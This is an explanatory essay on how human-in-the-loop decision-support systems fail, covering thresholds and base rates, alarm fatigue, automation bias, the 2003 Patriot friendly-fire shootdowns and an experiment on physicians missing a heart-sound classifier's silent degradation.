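# Failure modes of human-in-the-loop AI decision-support systems

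## How the systems work and the four places where they fail

A decision-support system is software that informs a person's decision. It reads data from a sensor or record, scores what it finds, and outputs a flag, a highlighted region or a recommendation. The system has a human in the loop when a person must judge or approve that output before it takes effect, or can at least stop it. Hospitals run such systems on patients' vital signs, police forces on photographs of faces, armies on radar returns, and schools on security camera footage. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it, such as a physician, soldier or security guard.

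*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three levels of human involvement: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In its broad sense, "in the loop" covers both those who approve and those who monitor. The two tend to fail in different ways. Someone who approves can accept a bad recommendation without checking it properly, while someone who monitors can fail to notice that anything needs stopping. Regulators rely heavily on both. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Whether that oversight works depends on what the person can see, knows how to do and has time to do.

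*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definitions of failure and related terms from an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. An error is a wrong state of the system, or a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is an error as it appears in the software. A failure occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function, or can't perform it within specified limits, and a failure mode is the form the failure takes. With a human in the loop, the software and the operator share responsibility for the required function, such as finding and treating a sick patient. The software can therefore meet its specification while the combined system fails.

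### From sensor to action

Most of these systems follow the same sequence: a sensor, signal processing, a model that produces a score, a threshold or highlight, an operator, and an action. The steps are unusually easy to see in an old military prototype, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the programme in 2008 to help soldiers spot distant people and vehicles, and announced the results in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012).

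Suppose a truck comes over a distant ridge. A 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod, with a 120-degree field of view, records the truck as a small patch of pixels. Signal processing then puts the raw data into a form that a model can use. In most imaging systems, this means steps such as correcting the exposure or cutting the frame into pieces. For the model, HRL Laboratories, which developed the system for DARPA, used algorithms that imitate how the human visual cortex scans a complex scene and pick out a set of regions, according to Microwave Journal's *HRL to Continue Work on Bio-Inspired Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System*. A model of this general kind scores each region, and a threshold determines which ones go forward. If the truck scores high enough, the software cues its image for the operator.

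Most operators look at an alert and think about it, but in the DARPA design the operator wears an electroencephalogram (EEG) cap, which records electrical activity in the brain, and watches about ten images a second. That is too fast for deliberate inspection, but an unexpected object tends to set off a brain signal called the P300, which researchers associate with evaluating or categorising what a person has just perceived. The computer uses this signal to mark which images mattered. Someone must then decide how to respond, and DARPA's published figures don't cover that decision.

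Without the operator, the camera and algorithms produced 810 false alarms an hour. With an operator wearing the cap, the number fell to five, and the system recognised 91% of targets. DARPA compared this with miss rates of 47% or more for soldiers using existing aids such as binoculars, cameras and portable radars.

These 2012 figures are the developer's own, and there are reasons to read them narrowly. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) described the test as a simulation in which a participant reviewed footage recorded at military sites. It gave false-alarm rates of 35% for computer vision alone and 0.2% for the full system, which match 810 and 5 false alarms divided by DARPA's count of 2,304 "target events" per hour, or about one event every second and a half. On real sentry duty there is usually nothing to detect, and a person who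 performs well on a dense stream of images may do much worse on a quiet night. DARPA's announcement also gives no detection rate for the algorithms alone, so readers can't tell how many real targets the human filter threw out along with the 805 false alarms. Devi Parikh, a computer scientist outside the project, told the magazine that P300 signals may vary enough to require training or processing for each wearer. The test supports the fairly modest conclusion that, on busy recorded footage, a person can remove nearly all of a detector's false alarms and still leave most of the targets in.

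### Where each kind of failure enters

The system can miss the truck at several points. Dust on the lens or heat shimmer over the sand can spoil the picture before any algorithm processes it. The EEG cap is a sensor too, and a loose electrode would corrupt the record of what the operator noticed. In a sensor or signal failure like these, the software works properly but receives bad data. The worst version is silent degradation, in which accuracy falls without an error message. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants, where an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so no trend is visible until the process is beyond control. She recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

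Even when the data are fine, the threshold can be in the wrong place. If the truck scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7, the operator never sees it. If the threshold is 0.2, the operator sees the truck along with a lot of vegetation. DARPA gave a passing bird and a swaying branch as examples of events that the algorithms highlight as possible indications of a threat. Such events would sometimes indicate one, but on a windy day in a forest most of the highlights would be caused by wind. A highlight can also mislead by marking the wrong part of an image and drawing the operator's eye away from the part that matters.

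The operator is the next place where the system can fail. The image of the truck may reach someone who is tired, who has never learned what a camouflaged truck looks like, or who recognises it but has no instructions about whom to tell. This class includes procedure as well as skill and attention, because the system can still do the wrong thing when the operator judges correctly. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, for example, a gun-detection alert still brought armed police after reviewers had cancelled it.

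In the remaining class of failures, the system works as its designers intended, but on a problem they didn't have in mind. DARPA tested its kit in desert at Yuma in Arizona, in tropical terrain in Hawaii and in open country at Camp Roberts in California. A crowded street at dusk would be harder, and good results in the desert are weak evidence of how well the kit would work there. The system may also face a novel target, meaning a kind of object missing from its design or training data. A low-flying drone might be one for a system trained on people and vehicles.

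Other classifications of these failures are similar. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School project on AI aids for firing decisions, lists corrupted operational data, operator-induced error, training sets that lack unusual scenarios, and "operational complexity that overwhelms the AI". It also lists deliberate attack, which can happen at any stage. For example, an adversary can jam the sensor or disguise the target. The list omits badly chosen thresholds, and its closest entry is a model optimised for the wrong cost function. The omission is surprising because moving a threshold changes the operator's daily work more than changing almost any other setting.

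### What a threshold does to the alerts

Four quantities describe the effect. *Sensitivity* is the share of real targets the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-targets it leaves unflagged. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are real targets. *Positive predictive value*, the one the operator experiences directly, is the share of alerts that are correct.

Suppose a hypothetical system screens 10,000 cases, 100 of which are targets (1% prevalence). At a lower threshold, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so the system flags 90 of the 100 targets but also 10% of the 9,900 non-targets, which is 990 false alerts. At a higher threshold, sensitivity drops to 70% and specificity rises to 98%.

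| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alerts | 90 | 70 |
| Missed targets | 10 | 30 |
| False alerts | 990 | 198 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 26% |

People who hear "90% accurate" often expect nine alerts in ten to be right. At the lower threshold, one in twelve is. The general formula shows why:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

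When targets are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If the threshold stays at the lower setting but the number of targets falls from 100 to 10, the system produces 9 true alerts and 999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alerts are correct. If half of the cases are targets, the same software produces alerts that are correct 90% of the time. A developer who tests on a data set with many targets will therefore report a much higher share of correct alerts than operators later see.

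The better threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alert. Moving to the higher threshold in the table removes 792 false alerts but adds 20 missed targets, or about 40 fewer false alerts for each additional miss. The lower threshold is therefore better if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alert. That may well be true when the target is a cancer, but probably isn't when it is a stolen bicycle.

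That calculation assumes that the operator treats every alert alike, however many there are, and this assumption tends to fail. Suppose the lower-threshold alerts are wrong eleven times out of twelve, and after some weeks the operator starts dismissing them at a glance. Once the operator dismisses more than 20 of the 90 true alerts, the sensitive setting catches fewer targets than the strict setting would with an operator who took every alert seriously. In work on cockpit warnings, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 analysis in which Sorkin and Woods similarly concluded that a person and an automated aid together can outperform the person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low. That is hard to achieve when hazards are rare, because a designer who insists on few misses must accept many false alarms.

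### Too little trust, and too much

This weakening of response is called alarm fatigue, and the idea behind it goes back to research on the "cry-wolf" effect, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* traces to Breznitz in 1983. Hospital figures are close to those in the table. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites a finding by Bonafide and colleagues that only 10–20% of clinical alarms require any intervention, on wards where alarms may sound hundreds of times a day. According to the review, the most dangerous result is an unexamined assumption that any given alarm is probably nothing.

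Researchers have not settled on a definition of alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications, found 27 methods of measuring it, and proposed a working definition: staff who keep hearing alarms that are very frequent or need no action become overloaded and emotionally strained, and respond less. Non-actionable alarms include true ones that call for no response, so improving a detector's accuracy would not remove the problem entirely. Most of the measurements are questionnaires, and they record how worn down staff feel more often than how many real emergencies staff miss.

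A 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary for such problems. They called the neglect of automation "disuse" and blamed it largely on false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate of the condition being detected when they trade false alarms against misses. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly or decide badly. "Abuse" is the automation of functions by designers and managers without regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain.

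Overreliance is now usually called automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in aviation research in the 1990s for the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. It produces *errors of commission*, in which people act on a wrong output, and *errors of omission*, in which they miss something because the system didn't flag it.

In an early experiment by Skitka and colleagues, volunteers responded to events shown on flight instruments, some with an automated aid and some without. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that when the aid failed to report an event that the dials plainly showed, volunteers got it wrong about 41% of the time. Volunteers with no aid missed 3% of the same events. People did even worse when the aid gave them false information.

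The clearest measurements of both kinds of error come from medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 senior medical students, who each prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients using simulated software. Every scenario included one drug that the patient should not have received. The researchers warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, told them always to check, and gave them easy access to a standard drug reference.

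Students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios and withheld the safe one in 64%, compared with 7% who withheld it without alerts. The warning and the reference book did not protect them from these errors. If we count only missed dangerous drugs, correct alerts lowered the miss rate by 41 percentage points and incorrect ones raised it by 29, so on balance these alerts would have done some good even if they were right only about half the time. The harm from automation bias has to be weighed against the tool's benefit, which was large in this experiment. However, the participants were students working on simulated cases, and every scenario contained a hazard, which is far from normal in everyday prescribing.

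The evidence that the bias exists is clearer than the evidence about what strengthens it. Lyell and colleagues found no effect from interruptions or from more complicated cases. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, the evidence on time pressure is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task. The paper also describes a strict measure of errors of commission, the number of cases in which a person starts with the right answer and drops it after seeing a wrong output. This requires a record of the person's answer before they saw the output, which few workplaces keep.

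The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the current scientific consensus document on AI risk, similarly concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The effect of effort matters for design because many systems let users accept an output with one click but require a written reason to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent chatbots make the bias worse by sounding sure of themselves, but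 found no study that had tested this directly.

Even a well-rested operator with balanced views about automation would have trouble watching a system for long periods. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, which had found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that nobody can monitor for rare abnormalities by eye, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But the operator won't notice when the alarm stops working if it has behaved acceptably for a long time. She noted that making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in. Staging artificial breakdowns of the computer to keep them alert doesn't solve it either, because they will stop trusting the computer.

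She was writing about process plants and flight decks, where an operator takes over a running process. A radiologist with a stack of images is in a somewhat different position but faces the same difficulty. An organisation usually installs a detector because it does some part of the job better than a person can, and then asks a person to catch its mistakes.

### When failures combine

Real failures usually fall into more than one class. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a typical combination, in which a usually reliable diagnostic system meets a patient unlike those in its training data and confidently but wrongly predicts a low risk of cancer. A busy clinician, who has learned over months that the system is normally right, stops looking for alternatives. This is a novel-target failure because the unfamiliar patient caused the wrong output, and also an operator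 failure because the clinician's habit of trusting the system let the error through.

A workable convention is to classify each case by where it began, which makes this one a novel-target failure. This doesn't determine who was to blame or which fix would be cheapest. Changing a procedure at the end of the chain can often be cheaper than replacing a sensor at the start. Some cases are also hard to classify. Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, for example, had seconds to decide about false tracks. Their shootdowns of friendly aircraft count as sensor and signal failures because the false tracks came first.

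## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003: false tracks and seconds to decide

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard them. The radar track of the Tornado was real, but the aircraft's identification signal had failed. In the F/A-18 case, according to the most detailed public account, the software was tracking a missile that did not exist.

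The batteries did well at their main job, stopping ballistic missiles, in the same weeks. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. It judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew sits, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software follows it as a "track" and gives it an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile. It bases the identity on the track's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification query, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's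 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen.

The query is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery transmits a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is ambiguous because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will reply.

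Crews could run Patriot in two modes, described in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defence. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop in the strict sense. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

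The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after using that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues note, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

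### The Tornado

The main public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, shortly before midnight British time, and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. Their IFF query got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

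The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF, which was meant to protect the crew, had a fault, most likely a loss of power. The ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the IFF had responded to any query during the mission. As in the silent degradation described earlier, some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for flying home without IFF.

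The battery's equipment didn't have the codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this isolation might have made the codes harder to get. The isolation may also have limited the crew's picture of the airspace, and the board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Mode 1 codes might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have disabled that mode as well.

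The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification rules, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification more narrowly to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. Both inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The RAF board took this to mean that the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

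### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired. Hawley writes that they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Pilots were also growing wary. According to Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 two days after the Tornado's loss, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board attributed the incident to the belief that the battery was an enemy missile system.

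On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because of the new precaution, this routine preparatory order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

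If Hawley is right, a working IFF transponder could hardly have prevented this, because the software wasn't tracking the jet. He attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding says more specifically that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft produced false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". This mechanism is plausible but not firmly established, since one of Ding's sources is a 2004 paper by Theodore Postol of MIT with a title that begins "An Informed Guess".

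The official findings are hard to reconcile with this account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that military investigators found that two batteries had misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

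The sources also differ on whether a person or the system decided to fire. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley states that the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode. Both could be right if the crew that shot down the Tornado was using semi-automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence's summary doesn't give the mode.

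Much of the evidence that might settle these questions is still unpublished. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*), and the summary it posted gave no reason for the misidentification. The full Defense Science Board report is classified. British officials published only a summary on the Tornado, and according to the Ministry of Defence's *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*, both families asked that no further details be released.

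### Signals, rules and training

The military knew about the weakness in IFF before the war. The Defense Science Board found that IFF's Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

Patriot had suffered from a known but uncorrected fault before. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. As Ding recounts, the software's tracking lost precision during long continuous operation. Specialists had already written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. In 2003, bad data instead led to attacks on aircraft that posed no threat.

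Missing or false data became dangerous because of the rules Patriot used to interpret them. Its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Like a threshold set too low, such broad criteria make false alarms more likely. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile in the campaign, which suggests that tighter rules would have missed few real threats, although planners couldn't have known that beforehand. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to operators'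 training.

There were also so many friendly flights that even a very low error rate could lead to wrongful engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units. If every flight had passed every unit, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The real number was lower, but the Defense Science Board still put possible observations in the millions. At an error rate of one in a million, 2.5 million chances would lead to two or three wrongful engagements on average.

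Patriot wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about 0.005%. But it made only 11 engagements, against nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. Ding's figure of 25%, or three in 12, includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot didn't fire. The military could have predicted the high share of mistakes, because the coalition's control of the air meant hostile targets would be rare.

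Crew training made the consequences worse. The RAF board found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews, trained them less and tested them on rote drills. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automation. After the shootdowns, a US general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A later experiment directly tested whether physicians would notice a heart-sound classifier gradually failing.

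Better training might not have been enough. Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the classification. The RAF board found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, which gives some reason to doubt Ding's argument. Still, waiting is hard for people who believe that a missile will hit them within a minute.

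Hawley describes the crews as overtrusting automation, as do Kahn and colleagues. "Automation bias" fits the Tornado case only loosely, because this crew had very little contrary evidence to discount. The symbol indicated a missile, and the IFF query got no answer. The crew was wrong mainly because these two indications weren't independent, since the classification relied partly on the missing reply. A more sceptical crew would still have needed another source of information, such as a link to headquarters.

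### The Navy's approach and the Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine and training. They support this by comparing Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air defence system. Both can identify tracks automatically, pick out targets for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless someone intervenes. The Army preferred the automatic setting and taught its crews to trust it. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identifying a track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and warned in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might not be working properly.

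The difference was smaller in an emergency. The manual advised getting as many air units as possible on an unidentified contact, but if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, sailors were to assume it was an enemy. A Navy crew following that advice could have made the same mistake about the Tornado.

A US Navy crew had made a much deadlier mistake in 1988. On 3 July, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, and the crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as if to attack.

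Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Vincennes case that a crew trained to be sceptical of automation can still misread correct output under stress. Ding places more emphasis on the display's design. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. His managers had some reasonable objections, including limited screen space and the risk of showing operators too much information.

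Ding also describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway in which Aegis helped cause the confusion. The software may have given the airliner a new track number and then assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked for an update under the old number would have received accurate readings for the wrong aircraft. If so, they went wrong by relying on the system rather than by distrusting it. Congressional and Navy investigators favoured "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread evidence that doesn't fit. It isn't clear from the public evidence which explanation is right.

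The 1988 Vincennes shootdown shows that giving people a larger role is not enough to prevent such accidents. But a few disasters in different wars can't establish whether the Navy's approach was safer than the Army's, and the shootdown may itself have shaped the manual.

### Supervision since then, and the comparison with AI

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That made another friendly shootdown less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley thought the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction led to no coalition losses.

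Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army had also begun teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications, although it hadn't lengthened training substantially. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events didn't follow the test script. US rules required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley had never seen a clear definition of the term and thought that in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

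Commanders' authority to intervene still helps only if they learn of a mistake in time. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group and narrowly missed another aircraft. The Navy released its investigation a year later, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported. The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, but according to Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, commanders saw the danger too late for that call to prevent the shootdown.

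Patriot in 2003 used criteria programmed by engineers, whereas many newer systems learn their criteria from data. The case is still relevant because much of what went wrong had little to do with how the software classified targets. A learned classifier could also get no IFF reply, operate among thousands of friendly aircraft for every missile, and give only a label to an operator with a minute to act. Ding argues more broadly that military AI will also be software, and will inherit the problems of buying software without involving its users early enough.

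A fault like Patriot's would be harder to find and fix in a neural network. The RAF board could examine Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, judge them too broad and say how to narrow them. A neural network has no such list of criteria, so its developers would have to infer from tests what it treats as a missile, and retraining it to stop misclassifying Tornados might change how it classifies something else. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School project on air and missile defence, warns that faulty or outdated training data could make an AI aid ineffective. It also warns that operators may distrust the computer and ignore it when it is right, a hazard that would have seemed remote to the crews of 2003.

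## Physicians and a heart-sound classifier that gradually stopped working

The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the software against. Physicians in a recent German experiment could replay each heart sound as often as they liked and judge it for themselves. Most still didn't report noticing anything when the software's advice went from nearly always right to always wrong.

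Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* to test whether people can catch silent degradation. A worn-out microphone or a software bug can cause it, but it can also happen when nothing is broken. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways. In "covariate shift", the mix of patients changes, as when a clinic takes a tool trained on obese younger men and uses it on older men who aren't obese. In "concept drift", the relationship between the readings and the correct answer changes.

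### The experiment

The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings through headphones and classified each one as normal or abnormal (containing a murmur or another pathological flow noise). A screen showed a trace of the signal over time, a spectrogram of its frequencies, and the AI's recommendation. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, with 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity.

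The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to control how often they were wrong. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, each with five abnormal recordings. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired the sound from one recording with the pictures from another, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

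Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording themselves before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this procedure, called cognitive forcing, to help participants notice and override bad advice. It also let the researchers measure how well participants did without the AI.

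Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because they apparently come from free-text answers, on which the two coders had only moderate initial agreement.

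Cognitive forcing didn't help. In the last block, the cognitive-forcing group scored 52%, close to chance, and the other group scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, a rough 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. That leaves little room for a benefit in that block, but it doesn't establish that forcing does harm. The AI was wrong about all ten recordings, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

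### Why the physicians doubted themselves

The cognitive-forcing group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so these participants could still tell a murmur from a normal heartbeat. But their confidence in their unaided answers was significantly lower by the third block, while their trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

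A simple calculation shows why this would be a natural mistake. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of recordings, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows how often they would disagree and how often she would be right when they did.

| AI's true accuracy | Disagreements per ten recordings | Share of disagreements in which the physician is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 14% |
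| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

If she believes the advertised accuracy, she should usually defer to the classifier, which is still the better policy at 90% accuracy but a bad one at 60%. The published trial sequence has no step in which participants learn the correct answer, so for most of the experiment the main sign of trouble was a rise in disagreements. From the first block to the second, she would see about two more disagreements in every ten recordings, which she could easily put down to a run of difficult recordings or her own poor ear.

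This explanation is less plausible in the last block, where a physician would disagree with the AI on eight recordings in ten. If she still believed the AI was 96% accurate, she would have to think she was wrong about roughly eight recordings in ten, which is far worse than guessing. Many participants evidently didn't keep count of their disagreements, or didn't conclude from them that the AI had become unreliable.

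The claim that confidence fell faster than trust is uncertain. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the advice fell by 0.35 on a five-point scale between the first and last blocks, and trust fell by almost the same amount, 0.37. The researchers asked about confidence on every recording but about trust only twice per block, so trust was probably the noisier measure, and a decline in it would take longer to become statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that the physicians lost confidence in themselves even though only the AI had got worse.

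### Evidence on cognitive forcing elsewhere

Recording a judgement first can't help people much if they then defer to a system they think is better than they are, but it has worked in other settings. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found that those who judged a scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation were more accurate and less likely to repeat its mistakes. The advantage came mostly from cases where the AI was wrong. Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than trainees with no AI.

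The difference may have arisen because the teachers had to settle on a teaching plan and a rationale for it, which gave them something to compare with the AI's answer, while the physicians only had to choose between two labels. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, argues that judging first may work by letting people think of alternatives before the AI's answer dominates. If so, forcing could help little in the heart-sound task, where physicians already knew that the only alternative to "normal" was "abnormal". The theory would predict more benefit in open-ended diagnosis, where a physician may never think of the right disease once the AI has proposed a wrong one.

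This is speculative, since the two experiments differ in many other ways. Schlicker and colleagues point out that forcing might also be worth the extra time because it could help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

### How far the results extend

The paper describes its participants as physicians, but 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced physicians. On average, participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5. Experience made no difference to the results, although a study with 11 experienced physicians could easily miss such an effect. A cardiologist who listens to hearts every day may be less willing to defer to the classifier.

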